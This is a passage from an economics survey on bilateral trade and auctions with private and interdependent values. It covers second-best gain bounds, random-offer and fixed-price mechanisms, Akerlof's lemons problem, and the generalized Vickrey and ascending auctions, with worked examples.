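The new proof is also much shorter, at least for one buyer and one seller. It assigns a multiplier to each constraint that rules out a lie and to the budget constraint. Any set of multipliers under which all payments cancel out gives an upper bound U on second-best gains, and the set with the lowest bound gives those gains exactly. So it is enough to show that first-best gains are at most 2U for every such U.

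Each bound U equals (1 + λ) times the expected gains from trade, calculated with virtual values instead of true ones. A virtual value is a true value adjusted for the rents that trading with that type creates. Take the buyer in Myerson's example, whose value is 20 or 100 with equal probability, and let λ = 1. Under the most natural set of prices, the 100 type's virtual value is also 100. But trading with the 20 type raises the 100 type's rent, so the 20 type's virtual value is only 20 − ½ × 80 = −20.

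Bergemann and colleagues recover true values from virtual values by letting types jump at random. In the example, a buyer with value 20 jumps to value 100 at a rate of ½ per unit of time, and the process stops at an exponentially distributed time with mean 1. The jump comes before the stop with probability ⅓, so the average virtual value at the end is ⅔ × (−20) + ⅓ × 100 = 20, the buyer's true value. Suitable jump rates exist for every type and every permitted set of prices. If a signal contains several numbers, the same jumps recover all of them.

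Because trade takes place only when it brings a gain, random variation in values can raise average gains but not lower them. First-best gains are therefore at most the expected virtual gains at the final types. But the jumps have changed how likely each type is. If α now stands for λ/(1 + λ), a process that runs for time θ multiplies the probability of any type by at most e^(αθ). With clocks θ₁ for the seller and θ₂ for the buyer, this gives

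first-best gains ≤ E[e^(α(θ₁ + θ₂))] × U/(1 + λ).

If the two clocks are independent, the average is (1 + λ)², and the bound is useless for large λ. But the argument only requires each clock to be exponential on its own, so the two can be linked. Bergemann and colleagues draw one number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and stop the buyer's process at −ln u and the seller's at −ln(1 − u). A long run on one side then always goes with a short run on the other. The average becomes the integral of [u(1 − u)]^(−α), which also appears in the worst-case family and is less than 2(1 + λ). First-best gains are therefore less than 2U. For λ = 9, the bound is 1.97U with linked clocks, compared with 10U with independent ones.

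With many traders, the proof compares the final types with a fresh draw from the original distributions and drops every trade whose buyer or seller does not match. Each trade involves only one buyer and one seller, so the bound includes only one such factor for each side, no matter how many traders there are. Multiplying by a factor for every trader would make the bound too weak to be useful.

### Subsidies and milder distributions

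A small outside subsidy can substantially raise the share of gains guaranteed in the worst case. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, study markets in which each buyer wants one item, each seller has one, and each signal is a single number. They prove that the one-half guarantee holds in these markets too. A subsidy worth 1% of the first-best gains raises the guarantee to at least 56.6%, and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. Guaranteeing full efficiency in all such markets requires a subsidy as large as the first-best gains, as it does in the uniform case.

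The worst-case distributions are unusual, and ruling them out improves the guarantee. In the family above, the buyer's value has a long thin tail. Many common distributions, including the uniform, instead have a monotone hazard rate, meaning that the density at x divided by the probability of a value above x never falls as x rises. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) show in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* that the exact guarantee is about 72.5% if the buyer's distribution has this property. The guarantee is 8/9 if each trader has only two possible values, and 4/5 if the buyer has two and the seller has any finite number.

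### Random offers

A designer needs detailed knowledge of both distributions to use the second-best rule. Random offers are much simpler. A coin toss picks one trader, who names the price that maximizes their expected profit, and the other trader accepts or refuses. In the uniform case, a seller with value c asks for (1 + c)/2. Expected gains are 1/8 whichever trader makes the offer, which is 3/4 of the first best and 8/9 of the second best.

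The coin toss matters because always letting the same side make the offer can lose most of the gains from trade. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) mentions the case of a seller with value 0 and a buyer whose value is at least t with probability 1/t, here for t from 1 to 1,000. Every asking price in that range brings in the same expected revenue, so the seller may as well ask for 1,000. The buyer then accepts one time in a thousand, and expected gains are 1 out of a possible 7.9. If the buyer makes the offer instead, the buyer offers 0, the seller accepts, and no gains are lost.

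Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao proved in 2017 that random offers always achieve at least half of the *second-best* gains. In 2021, two groups found counterexamples showing that random offers do not always achieve half of the first-best gains. Others have since found worse cases, including one from an AI-guided evolutionary search. Jo (2026), in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, brought the share of first-best gains down to 0.460, and Shang and Chen (2026), in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, brought it down to 0.437. Jo also raised the guaranteed share slightly, from 1/3.15 to 1/π, and Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, raised it to 1/e, or about 0.368. They also show that 1/e is the exact guarantee for a generalized version of the rule in markets with many traders. For one buyer and one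 seller, the best possible guarantee for random offers is between 0.368 and 0.437, which is below the one half that the second best guarantees.

### Fixed prices

A fixed price is simpler still. The designer sets it using only the distributions of values, and the two sides trade if both accept it. Each trader then has a dominant strategy. Conversely, if both traders have dominant strategies and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, the price cannot depend on either report.

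The drawback of this robustness is that fixed prices do not guarantee any positive share of the gains, as Blumrosen and Dobzinski proved. Suppose that, for every t between 0 and 1, the buyer's value is at least t with probability e^(−kt) and the seller's is at most t with probability e^(−k(1 − t)). A fixed price of t then leads to a deal with probability e^(−k), the product of the two. Integrating this over t gives the first-best gains, which are also e^(−k). But in the deals made at a fixed price, the buyer's value is on average at most 1/k above the price, and the seller's at most 1/k below it. A fixed price therefore captures at most 2/k of the first-best gains, or 10% if k = 20. Worthwhile deals are spread over the whole range of values, so a single price misses most of them. Random offers capture about 74% of the first-best gains for large k, because whoever makes the offer can adjust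 it to their own value.

*The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) examines whether dominant-strategy rules do better if the buyer may pay more than the seller receives, with the difference wasted. For some distributions, a randomized rule of this kind leaves both traders far better off than any fixed price. But these rules cannot guarantee any constant share of the first-best gains.

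### Gains and total welfare

Many published guarantees concern total welfare, which is the value of the object to whoever ends up with it. If the seller's value is 90 and the buyer's is 100, failing to trade loses all of the gains but only 10% of the welfare. Welfare equals the seller's value plus any gains from trade, so a rule that guarantees some share of the gains guarantees at least the same share of welfare, but a welfare guarantee does not imply the same guarantee for the gains. In the worst-case family for the second best, and in the fixed-price example with a large k, nearly every seller has a value close to 1, so never trading would keep almost all of the welfare. The welfare share also depends on where the scale starts, since adding 1,000 to both traders' values leaves the gains unchanged but makes any loss a much smaller share of welfare.

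Welfare guarantees are therefore much higher. The best fixed price always keeps at least 73.8% of first-best welfare, although it guarantees no share of the gains. Dobzinski and Shaulker reach 74.6% by letting the buyer make an offer at or above a minimum price. The exact guarantee for the second best is about 88.8%, according to *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026).

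## What changes when the seller's information bears on the buyer's value?

The losses so far arose even though the buyer knew exactly what the object was worth to them. A used-car buyer often does not know this, while the seller has a good idea. That difference can stop trade completely, even if both sides are certain the car is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

### The market for lemons

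*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which owners know the quality of their cars and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart. If that price is too low for the owners of the best cars, those owners don't sell. The average quality on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

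In Akerlof's numerical example, no car sells at any price. In one version, quality q is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the car is worth q to the seller and kq to the buyer, with k = 1.5. If the buyer offers a price p of at most 1, the seller accepts only when q is below p. The cars sold then have an average quality of p/2 and are worth an average of 0.75p to the buyer, who loses a quarter of the price on average. Offering more than 1 doesn't help, because the average car is worth only 0.75 to the buyer. The buyer therefore does best to offer nothing, and the average gain from trade of 0.25 is lost.

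William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, who ran the jar auctions described earlier, also used a takeover version of this problem in experiments, known as "acquiring a company". A buyer who offers 0.6 loses 0.15 on average if the owner accepts. The owner accepts only if the company is worth less than 0.6 to them, and such a company is worth on average 0.3 to the owner and 0.45 to the buyer. The offer can look good for both sides because the average over all companies is higher, at 0.5 for the owner and 0.75 for the buyer. This is the winner's curse again, but here the buyer gets the bad news from the seller's acceptance instead of from rivals' low bids.

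Trade fails because only the seller knows q. The two sides could trade at any price between 0.5 and 0.75 if neither knew q, or at any price between q and 1.5q if both did.

### Why no other mechanism does better

Instead of setting a single price, a mechanism could offer the seller a choice between a certain sale at a low price and a small chance of a sale at a high price. The owner of a good car loses less if the sale falls through, and so is more willing to take the chance. The seller's choice would then reveal something about the car's quality.

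Samuelson (1984) and Myerson (1985) worked out how much such mechanisms can achieve when only the seller is informed. *The Role of Commitment in Bilateral Trade* (Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri, 2014) restates Samuelson and Myerson's theorem for general values and costs.

Let x(q) be the probability of trade when the seller reports q, and U(q) the seller's expected gain over keeping the car. A lie changes the terms of the sale but not what the car is worth to the seller, so the information rent has the same form as with private values:

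U(q) = U(1) + ∫ x(t) dt, with t running from q to 1.

A fraction t of sellers have a quality below t, so the average rent is the integral of t·x(t) from 0 to 1, or E[q·x(q)]. Trade at quality q creates a gain of (k − 1)q, so the average gain is (k − 1)E[q·x(q)]. The buyer gets what is left after the seller's share:

buyer's expected payoff = (k − 2)E[q·x(q)] − U(1).

The worst-off seller, with q = 1, must not lose, so U(1) is at least 0 and the buyer's payoff is at most (k − 2)E[q·x(q)]. If k is below 2, this bound is negative for any mechanism with a chance of trade, so the buyer refuses to take part. If k is 2 or more, the buyer can offer a price of 1. Every seller accepts, and the average car is worth k/2 to the buyer, which is at least the price.

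The outcome thus jumps from no trade to full efficiency at k = 2. When k is 1.99, trade would create 0.495 on average, but no trade takes place. The guarantee of at least half of the gains, which Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in 2026 for independent private values, therefore does not carry over to this case. But when k is just below 2, a small subsidy can achieve all the gains. A buyer who pays a price of 1 loses 1 − k/2 on average, so for k = 1.99 an outside subsidy of 0.005 would be enough to gain the full 0.495. For k = 1.5, the necessary subsidy is 0.25, as much as trade creates.

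With independent private values, efficient trade is possible if only one side has private information or if the gains from trade are certain. If only the seller is informed and the buyer's value is a known number v, a price of v is efficient, because the seller accepts exactly when its own value is lower. If both are informed but the buyer's value is always higher, a fixed price works, as before. The lemons problem meets both conditions, yet all trade can disappear.

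The price of v works because, like VCG payments, it makes the seller take full account of the buyer's value. But the buyer's value for the car is kq, and only the seller knows q. A seller who was paid k times the quality they reported would always report q = 1.

### When some trade survives

The complete breakdown depends on the worst car being worth nothing to either side. Gerardi and colleagues use an example of Samuelson's in which the buyer's value is kq plus a fixed amount Δ. With k = 1.5 and Δ = 0.1, the cars on offer at a price of 0.4 have an average quality of 0.2 and are worth 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the buyer, who just breaks even. The best 60% of cars remain unsold, and the gains average 0.08 out of a possible 0.35. No mechanism does better. The buyer's payoff is at most the average of x(q)(0.1 − 0.5q), so the surplus from cars with q below 0.2 has to cover any sales above that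 level, and it is best used on the cars just above 0.2 first. With Δ = 0.25 or more, every car can be sold.

When quality comes in discrete levels, offering the seller a choice between a certain sale and a chance of one can do better than a single price. Gerardi and colleagues consider three equally likely qualities, worth 0, 4 and 9 to the seller and 2, 5 and 12 to the buyer. At a price of 9, every seller accepts, but the average good is worth only 6.3 to the buyer. At a price of 4, sellers of the two lowest qualities accept, but their goods are worth only 3.5 to the buyer on average. Only the lowest quality can therefore trade at a single price, and this trade achieves a third of the possible gains.

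Suppose the seller can instead choose between a certain sale at 1.8 and a one-in-five chance of selling at 9. The seller of the worst good gets 1.8 on average either way and is therefore willing to take the certain sale. Sellers of the other two goods prefer the chance. This mechanism raises the share of the gains from trade to 47%, which is the second best.

The buyer breaks even overall, but only because it earns 0.2 on each of the worst goods. When the price is 9, the good is worth 8.5 on average, so the buyer would like to back out. The mechanism therefore requires the buyer to commit before seeing the price.

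If the buyer can refuse after seeing the price, the best possible share of the gains falls only slightly, to 46%. Gerardi and colleagues prove that repeated offers by the informed seller can reach this level if both sides are patient. More generally, they prove that the best equilibrium of this kind of bargaining is as efficient as any mechanism that lets the buyer refuse. Patience helps less if the uninformed buyer makes all the offers. Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang had shown that this game has only one equilibrium outcome, which achieves just under a third of the gains in the example.

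### When both sides are informed

Suppose now that the seller has a signal s and the buyer a signal b, independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The object is worth b + gs to the buyer and s + gb to the seller. The number g measures how much each trader's information matters to the other. Values are private if g = 0. A higher signal for one trader raises the other's value if g is positive and lowers it if g is negative. Let g be below 1, so single crossing holds, meaning each signal matters more to the trader who has it.

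The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by (1 − g)(b − s), so trade is efficient exactly when b is above s, whatever g is. The average of b − s is 1/6 when negative differences count as zero, so the first-best gains are (1 − g)/6.

The rents do not depend on g at all. If the buyer's signal is a little higher, its value rises by the same amount, and it buys with probability b. Its gain must therefore rise at rate b, which gives a rent of b²/2, or 1/6 on average. The seller's rent is (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, so the subsidy required for efficient trade is

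1/3 − (1 − g)/6 = (1 + g)/6.

The deficit test used to prove the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem gives the same answer. The buyer would still have bought with a signal as low as b = s, so under the pricing rule from the earlier two-company example, the buyer pays (1 + g)s and the seller receives (1 + g)b. An outsider must cover the difference of (1 + g)(b − s) whenever they trade, so the expected deficit is (1 + g)/6.

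Without a subsidy, the traders again have to give up the least valuable deals. After rents are paid, each trade adds (2 − g)(b − s) − 1 to the budget on average, so b − s must average at least 1/(2 − g) over completed trades. The second-best rule allows trade only when b − s is at least h = (1 + g)/(2(2 − g)), and keeps a share of (1 − h)²(1 + 2h) of the first-best gains.

| g | First-best gains | Subsidy for full efficiency | Smallest b − s that leads to trade | Share of gains kept without a subsidy |
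|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.317 | 0.86 | 5% |

Positive dependence reduces both the gains from trade and the share of those gains that the traders can keep. A higher signal raises both traders' values, so it changes the gap between them less, but each trader is just as tempted to misreport as they would be without the dependence.

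When g = −1, the traders' interests coincide. If we add 1 to both values to make them positive, the buyer's value is 1 + b − s and the seller's is 1 + s − b. At a price of 1, each trader gains b − s from trade. Both therefore want to trade exactly when b is above s, and neither has a reason to lie.

### Positive and negative dependence in general

Researchers worked out the role of the sign of g in stages. In *Partnerships, Lemons and Efficient Trade*, Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (1999) concluded that efficient trade between two parties is possible only in trivial cases, where one trader's value is always higher than the other's. They also found that trade can fail even when both sides know that it is always efficient, which generalizes Akerlof's result. The first conclusion cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because at g = −1 efficient trade is possible even though either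 trader may value the object more.

In a revised version of their paper, Fieseler and colleagues conclude that efficient trade is harder than with private values if each agent's value rises with the others' signals, and easier if it falls. Even in the easier case, efficient trade can require a subsidy. In the example, some subsidy is necessary for any g above −1. In the published version of 2003, they derive exact conditions for efficient trade and trace the effect to the budget, because interdependence changes the payments that keep agents honest.

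These results concern signals that are single numbers and satisfy single crossing. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, use the same uniform example but let g differ between the traders. They find that for any two values of g between 0 and 1, trade cannot be efficient, voluntary and budget-balanced if the mechanism fixes all payments before anyone experiences what the object is worth.

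Earlier, Thomas Gresik studied the second best with interdependent values in *Ex ante incentive efficient trading mechanisms without the private valuation restriction* (1991). The paper concerns mechanisms that do as well as possible on average, judged before the traders learn their signals, subject to the incentive constraints. Kunimoto and Zhang also credit Gresik with a condition for fully efficient trade that differs from the one Fieseler and colleagues found.

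Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on the order in which the traders learn their signals. Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, let the buyer learn its signal first and ask the seller to commit before learning its own. Efficient trade then becomes possible with private values, but it may not be with interdependent values, depending on how the seller's cost responds to the buyer's signal in the cases where they trade.

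In the example, a seller who commits early only has to break even on average, so it can give up its rent in advance. The buyer already knows b, so it still needs a rent of 1/6. The gains from trade, (1 − g)/6, cover that rent if g is zero or negative, but not if g is positive.

### Changing who knows what

In the car example with k = 1.5, trade becomes possible again if the buyer is the one who knows q. At a price of 0.75, the buyer takes only cars with q above 0.5. These are worth 0.75 to the seller on average, so the seller breaks even. Half of the cars are sold, and because they are the better half, the traders realize 75% of the gains from trade. This is the second best. A seller who sets the price to maximize profit would ask 1.125 and sell only the best quarter of the cars, realizing 44% of the gains.

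But an informed buyer also makes full efficiency impossible, however large k is. A buyer who knows that the car is worthless will pay nothing for it, so for every car to sell, the price would always have to be zero, which the seller would refuse. When the seller is informed instead, k = 2 is enough for every car to sell.

In medical insurance, buyers often know more than the seller about their own health, which determines the seller's costs. Akerlof used this to explain why people over 65 had difficulty buying medical insurance at any price. As the premium rises, healthier people drop out and the remaining applicants cost more to insure. He cited a 1956 survey of 2,809 American families in which hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. The survey fits his explanation but is weak evidence for it. As Akerlof noted, most medical insurance came through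 group policies, which in effect required good health because members had to be fit for work. Many people would therefore have lost their cover on retirement even if insurers had known everything about their health.

Trade can also fail when the buyer and seller have the same information. According to Carroll (2013), in *Robust Trade in Lemons Markets*, when the price is set in advance, the gains from trade are smallest under information that both sides share. For example, suppose the price of the car is 0.5 and both sides learn only whether q is above or below 0.66. If q is below 0.66, the car is worth 0.495 to the buyer on average, so the buyer refuses. If q is above 0.66, the car is worth 0.83 to the seller on average, so the seller refuses.

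In *Lemonade from Lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2023) study sales in which the seller names the price and the two sides' information can take any form. They assume that the object is never worth less to the buyer than to the seller. They find that any division of the gains from trade that leaves neither side worse off than without trade can arise in equilibrium under some information structure, even the division that gives the buyer all the gains.

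For the car with k = 1.5, this happens at a price of 0.5, which is the seller's average value. Suppose the buyer knows nothing about quality, and the seller knows only whether the car is of the lowest quality. The seller always asks 0.5, and the buyer accepts because the car is worth 0.75 to them on average. The seller's small advantage in information keeps the price down, because the buyer would take a higher price as a sign that the car was worthless and refuse.

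A buyer who knows q exactly can no longer get the whole gain from trade. An uninformed seller earns 1/16 by asking 1.125, and Kartik and Zhong prove that when the buyer is fully informed, giving the seller information cannot reduce its profit below that. But the right information for the seller can make trade fully efficient and leave the buyer with as much as 3/16, out of a total gain of 1/4. A consumer can therefore do better by knowing less about a product, or by facing a seller who knows something about the product's value that the consumer does not.

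Kartik and Zhong show that a single information structure can support every one of these divisions, as well as no trade, depending on what the buyer would infer from prices the seller never charges.

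## When can efficiency be achieved if each agent's information is a single number?

The buyer and seller in the last section's uniform example could trade efficiently with a subsidy, even though each one's signal mattered to the other, because the pricing rule already made both of them honest. In many auctions, the seller has no private information and can keep whatever the bidders pay, so payments among the bidders need not balance. Efficiency then requires only payments that make bidders honest when the good always goes to whoever values it most. If each signal is a single number, such payments exist as long as each bidder's signal affects its own value more than its rivals' values.

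### The generalized Vickrey auction

The pricing rule introduced earlier for two companies is the simplest version of the generalized Vickrey auction, which Dasgupta and Maskin developed for interdependent values. The winner pays what its value would have been at the lowest signal with which it would still have won.

If those companies' values are v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ and v₂ = s₂ + ½s₁, and their signals are 0.8 and 0.6, the good is worth 1.1 to bidder 1 and 1.0 to bidder 2, so bidder 1 wins. It would have won with any signal above 0.6, and at that signal the good would have been worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 to it. Bidder 1 therefore pays 0.9 and gains 0.2.

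Bidder 1 cannot lower the price of 0.9 because it depends only on bidder 2's report. The price would be 1.0 if the winner paid the loser's value, as in an ordinary Vickrey auction. But that value includes half of bidder 1's own report, so bidder 1 could report 0.61, still win, and cut the price to 0.905.

If bidder 2 is honest, bidder 1 profits from winning at that price exactly when bidder 1 has the higher value. So honesty is again an ex post equilibrium, whatever the bidders believe about each other's signals.

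Honesty is still not a dominant strategy. An honest bidder can overpay if its rival exaggerates, as the first section showed, and can miss a profitable purchase if its rival understates. Suppose bidder 1's signal is 0.5 and bidder 2's is 0.6, but bidder 2 reports 0.52. Bidder 1 loses if it reports honestly, although by exaggerating its signal it could have bought a good worth 0.8 to it for 0.78.

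The rule also works with more bidders, including the three buyers for whom sealed bids could not select the right winner. Their values are v₁ = s₁ + ½s₂ + ¼s₃, v₂ = s₂ + ¼s₁ + ½s₃ and v₃ = s₃. If s₁ = s₂ = 1 and s₃ = 0.9, the values are 1.725, 1.7 and 0.9. Buyer 1 wins and pays about 1.692, the value it would have if its own signal were just low enough to tie with buyer 2. If s₃ is 1.2 instead, buyer 2 wins.

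### Why single crossing is needed

The argument for honesty relied on the assumption that a higher signal can turn a bidder from a loser into the efficient winner, but never the reverse. Single crossing guarantees this, and without it an efficient auction may be impossible.

Suppose the good is worth 1 + s to bidder 1 and 2s to bidder 2, and only bidder 1 knows s. Efficiency gives the good to bidder 1 only when s is below 1. Let t(r) be the payment that bidder 1 receives if it reports r. When s = 0.5, honesty brings it the good and t(0.5), while a report of 1.5 brings only t(1.5). When s = 1.5, the honest report is the one that brings no good. Honesty in both cases requires

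1.5 + t(0.5) ≥ t(1.5) and t(1.5) ≥ 2.5 + t(0.5).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≥ 2.5, which is false whatever the payments are. Bidder 1 values the good more when s is high, so if it would accept a payment to give up the good at s = 1.5, it would also accept that payment at s = 0.5.

Differences in costs can produce this problem. In another of Dasgupta and Maskin's examples, oil sells for 4 a unit. Company 1 has a fixed drilling cost of 1 and pays 2 for each unit it extracts, while company 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and pays 1 a unit. A field of s units is therefore worth 2s − 1 to company 1 and 3s − 2 to company 2. Company 1 should drill fields of between ½ and 1 units, and company 2 should drill larger ones. If only company 1 has tested the field, it has no reason to admit that the field is large. The example assumes that only the driller can measure the oil afterwards.

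Single crossing is more plausible when bidders have similar uses for the good. In Maskin's model, where values have a common part and a personal part, a buyer's signal is informative about both parts of its own value but only the common part of a rival's, so the signal affects the buyer's own value more than the rival's. Dasgupta and Maskin require single crossing only at signals where two bidders tie for the highest value, because the efficient winner changes only at those signals.

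Their impossibility argument also assumes independent signals. In *On Efficiency of the English Auction*, Birulin and Izmalkov (2009) describe an exception with correlated signals. In their example, bidder 2's signal raises bidder 1's value twice as fast as it raises bidder 2's value, so bidder 2 should win only when its signal is low. But a low signal suggests that bidder 1's signal is high, which makes the good more valuable to both, so bidder 2 expects the good to be worth more when its own signal is low. If bidder 1 always makes the same suitably chosen bid, bidder 2 is willing to outbid it exactly when bidder 2 should win.

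### Choices among many alternatives

Many decisions involve more than who gets a single good. When a government licenses several firms to use an invention, for example, each firm may care which of its rivals also get a licence. Jehiel and Moldovanu found a condition for such decisions when payoffs are weighted sums of the signals. The alternatives can be ranked by how much an agent's signal raises that agent's own payoff, or by how much it raises the total payoff of all agents. If the two rankings are the same for every agent, some payments make honest reporting compatible with efficiency.

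In symbols, let aₖⱼ be the effect of agent *i*'s signal on agent *j*'s payoff under alternative k. For any two alternatives k and m,

aₖᵢ > aₘᵢ must imply Σⱼ aₖⱼ > Σⱼ aₘⱼ.

With one good and two bidders, this condition is single crossing again. A bidder's signal affects that bidder's payoff only if the bidder wins, so the signal must also raise total value by more when the bidder wins than when the rival wins.

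Dasgupta and Maskin's example with two goods, A and B, shows how the payments work. Buyer 1 has signal t₁ and buyer 2 has signal t₂.

| Allocation | Buyer 1's value | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Both goods to buyer 1 | 5t₁ + 2t₂ | 5t₁ + 2t₂ |
| A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 | 3t₁ + t₂ | 4t₁ + 3t₂ |
| B to buyer 1, A to buyer 2 | 2t₁ | 2½t₁ + 2t₂ |
| Both goods to buyer 2 | 0 | 2t₁ + 4t₂ |

The numbers in front of t₁ fall from top to bottom in both columns, so buyer 1's signal meets the condition. When t₁ = 3 and t₂ = 2, buyer 1 should get both goods, which are worth 19 to it. Its price depends on the points at which each good should pass to buyer 2 as t₁ falls and t₂ stays fixed. Good B should pass at t₁ = 2, where it is worth 6 to buyer 2. Good A should pass at t₁ = 1, where it adds 5 to buyer 2's value. Buyer 1 pays the sum, 11, and gains 8. If it understated its signal to get only A, it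 would pay 5 for a good worth 11 and gain 6.

Jehiel and Moldovanu also charge each agent for the effect of its report on everyone else, a principle they trace to the economist Arthur Pigou. The payments do not depend on how the signals are distributed, and honesty is again an ex post equilibrium. Because the condition consists of inequalities, it usually still holds after small changes in the weights, but this is no longer true when signals have several dimensions.

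### Contingent bids

The seller has to know every bidder's valuation function to compute values from reported signals. Dasgupta and Maskin avoid this requirement by letting each bidder submit a bid that depends on the other bidder's value, in effect saying, "If the good is worth x to you, I bid y."

In the example with signals 0.8 and 0.6, bidder 1 knows that v₂ = s₂ + 0.4, so if bidder 2's value is v₂, its signal must be v₂ − 0.4. Bidder 1's own value is then 0.8 + ½(v₂ − 0.4), so it submits the rule 0.6 + ½v₂. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 submits 0.45 + ½v₁. The seller looks for a pair of values that satisfies both rules and finds the true values, v₁ = 1.1 and v₂ = 1.0, so bidder 1 wins.

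To set the price, the seller finds the lowest fixed bid p with which bidder 1 could have matched the bid given by bidder 2's rule. Solving p = 0.45 + ½p gives 0.9, the same price as before. The seller never needed to know the signals or how they affected values. With two bidders, Dasgupta and Maskin require that any increase in a bidder's bid be smaller than the increase in the other bidder's value that caused it, so that at most one pair of values fits both rules. With more bidders, several sets of values may fit, and the bidders choose among them in a second stage.

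The bidders still need to know something about each other. With two bidders, however, each rule only has to be right at the point where both would value the good equally, so bidder 2 only has to work out the figure of 0.9. A bidder who knows nothing about its rival's values can submit a single fixed number, as in an ordinary second-price auction.

Ito and Parkes used contingent bids to design an efficient auction of one item for a particular linear model of values. They extended it to an approximately efficient auction of several items in which each bidder wants one specific bundle.

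### When simpler auctions are enough

Maskin showed in 1992 that with two bidders and single crossing, even the ordinary sealed-bid Vickrey auction has an efficient equilibrium. In the example, each bidder bids what the good would be worth to it if its rival had the same signal, which is 1½ times its own signal. The bids are 1.2 and 0.9, so bidder 1 wins and again pays 0.9. *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, builds on this result with an auction that sells many units through what amounts to a series of auctions between pairs of bidders.

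With three or more bidders, sealed bids can be inefficient because they cannot respond to what the other bidders know. An ascending, or English, auction can solve this problem because the price rises continuously and everyone sees when a bidder drops out. In the example with three buyers, buyer 3 drops out when the price reaches s₃, so buyers 1 and 2 learn s₃ and can take it into account. Buyer 3 also has a reason to reveal its signal accurately, because it might win. With contingent bids, a buyer who is sure to lose does equally well whether or not it bids honestly.

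But single crossing is not always enough for an ascending auction. Perry and Reny found a counterexample in which

v₁ = s₁ + s₂s₃, v₂ = s₂ + ½s₁, v₃ = s₃,

and all signals lie between 0 and 1. Suppose s₁ = 0.3. If s₂ = 0.35 and s₃ = 0.5, the good is worth 0.475 to bidder 1 and 0.5 to each rival, so bidder 1 should lose. If s₂ = 0.65 and s₃ = 0.8, it is worth 0.82 to bidder 1 and 0.8 to each rival, so bidder 1 should win. If the rivals stay in until the price reaches their values, bidder 1 has to leave before 0.5 in the first case and stay past 0.8 in the second. Until somebody drops out, it cannot tell the two cases apart. Perry and Reny proved that no equilibrium of the ascending auction is efficient here. The generalized Vickrey auction still works, because it collects all the signals before choosing a winner.

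The difficulty is that s₂ and s₃ together can raise bidder 1's value faster than the values of bidders 2 and 3, although neither signal does so alone. Birulin and Izmalkov rule this out with a stronger condition. If the signals of some of the bidders tied for the highest value rise slightly, at least one bidder whose signal rose must still have the highest value. When this condition holds, the ascending auction has an efficient ex post equilibrium in which bidders drop out when the price reaches what they believe the good is worth to them. When it fails, no efficient equilibrium exists, apart from some unusual cases. Vijay Krishna had earlier found two sufficient conditions in *Asymmetric English auctions* (2003). One of them, average crossing, requires that among bidders tied for the highest value, each bidder's signal raise any rival's value by less than the average increase in the group.

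The ascending auction therefore works in fewer settings than the generalized Vickrey auction, but it is much easier to run because the seller only has to see who is still bidding. Izmalkov has shown that letting bidders re-enter after dropping out makes efficiency possible under weaker conditions, but re-entry also gives bidders a way to send each other messages and collude.

All these equilibria depend on what bidders know about each other's valuation functions. According to the doctoral thesis *Essays on the Economics of Information in Auctions*, slight uncertainty about one bidder's function is enough to make both the ascending and the second-price auction inefficient.

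### Evidence from the laboratory

*An experimental analysis of auctions with interdependent valuations* (Kirchkamp and Moldovanu, 2001) tests whether people can use the information that an ascending auction reveals. Bidders were placed in groups of three, arranged in a circle. Each bidder valued the good at their own signal plus α times the signal of the neighbour on their right, with signals drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Single crossing holds if α is below 1. The experiment had six sessions of 12 to 18 people and compared an ascending auction with a sealed-bid second-price auction.

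Suppose α = ½ and the signals of bidders 1, 2 and 3 are 24, 0 and 16. Bidder 2's signal matters to bidder 1, bidder 3's to bidder 2, and bidder 1's to bidder 3. The values are therefore 24, 8 and 28, and bidder 3 should win. In the sealed auction, equilibrium bids are 33, 0 and 22, so bidder 1 wins. In the ascending auction, bidder 2 drops out at 0, so bidder 1 learns that the good is worth 24 to it and stays in until the price reaches 24. Bidder 3's value depends on the signal of bidder 1, who is still bidding. If bidder 1 drops out at a price p, its signal must be p, and the good is worth 16 + ½p to bidder 3. This is more than p for any price below 32, so bidder 3 is still bidding when bidder 1 drops out, and wins.

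At α = ½, the only weight below 1 that every session used for both formats, the ascending auction chose the right winner more often in all six sessions, though it was not fully efficient. Its advantage came from cases like this one, where one bidder has the highest signal and another has the highest value. When the same bidder had both, the two formats did about equally well. Sellers earned about the same from both formats, as theory predicts for this design, and bidders earned more in the ascending auction.

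The participants handled the easier inference much better than the harder one. Those in bidder 1's position responded to the first exit about as strongly as theory predicts, and to their own signal about two-thirds as strongly as predicted. Those in bidder 3's position responded to both the first exit and their own signal less than a fifth as strongly as predicted.

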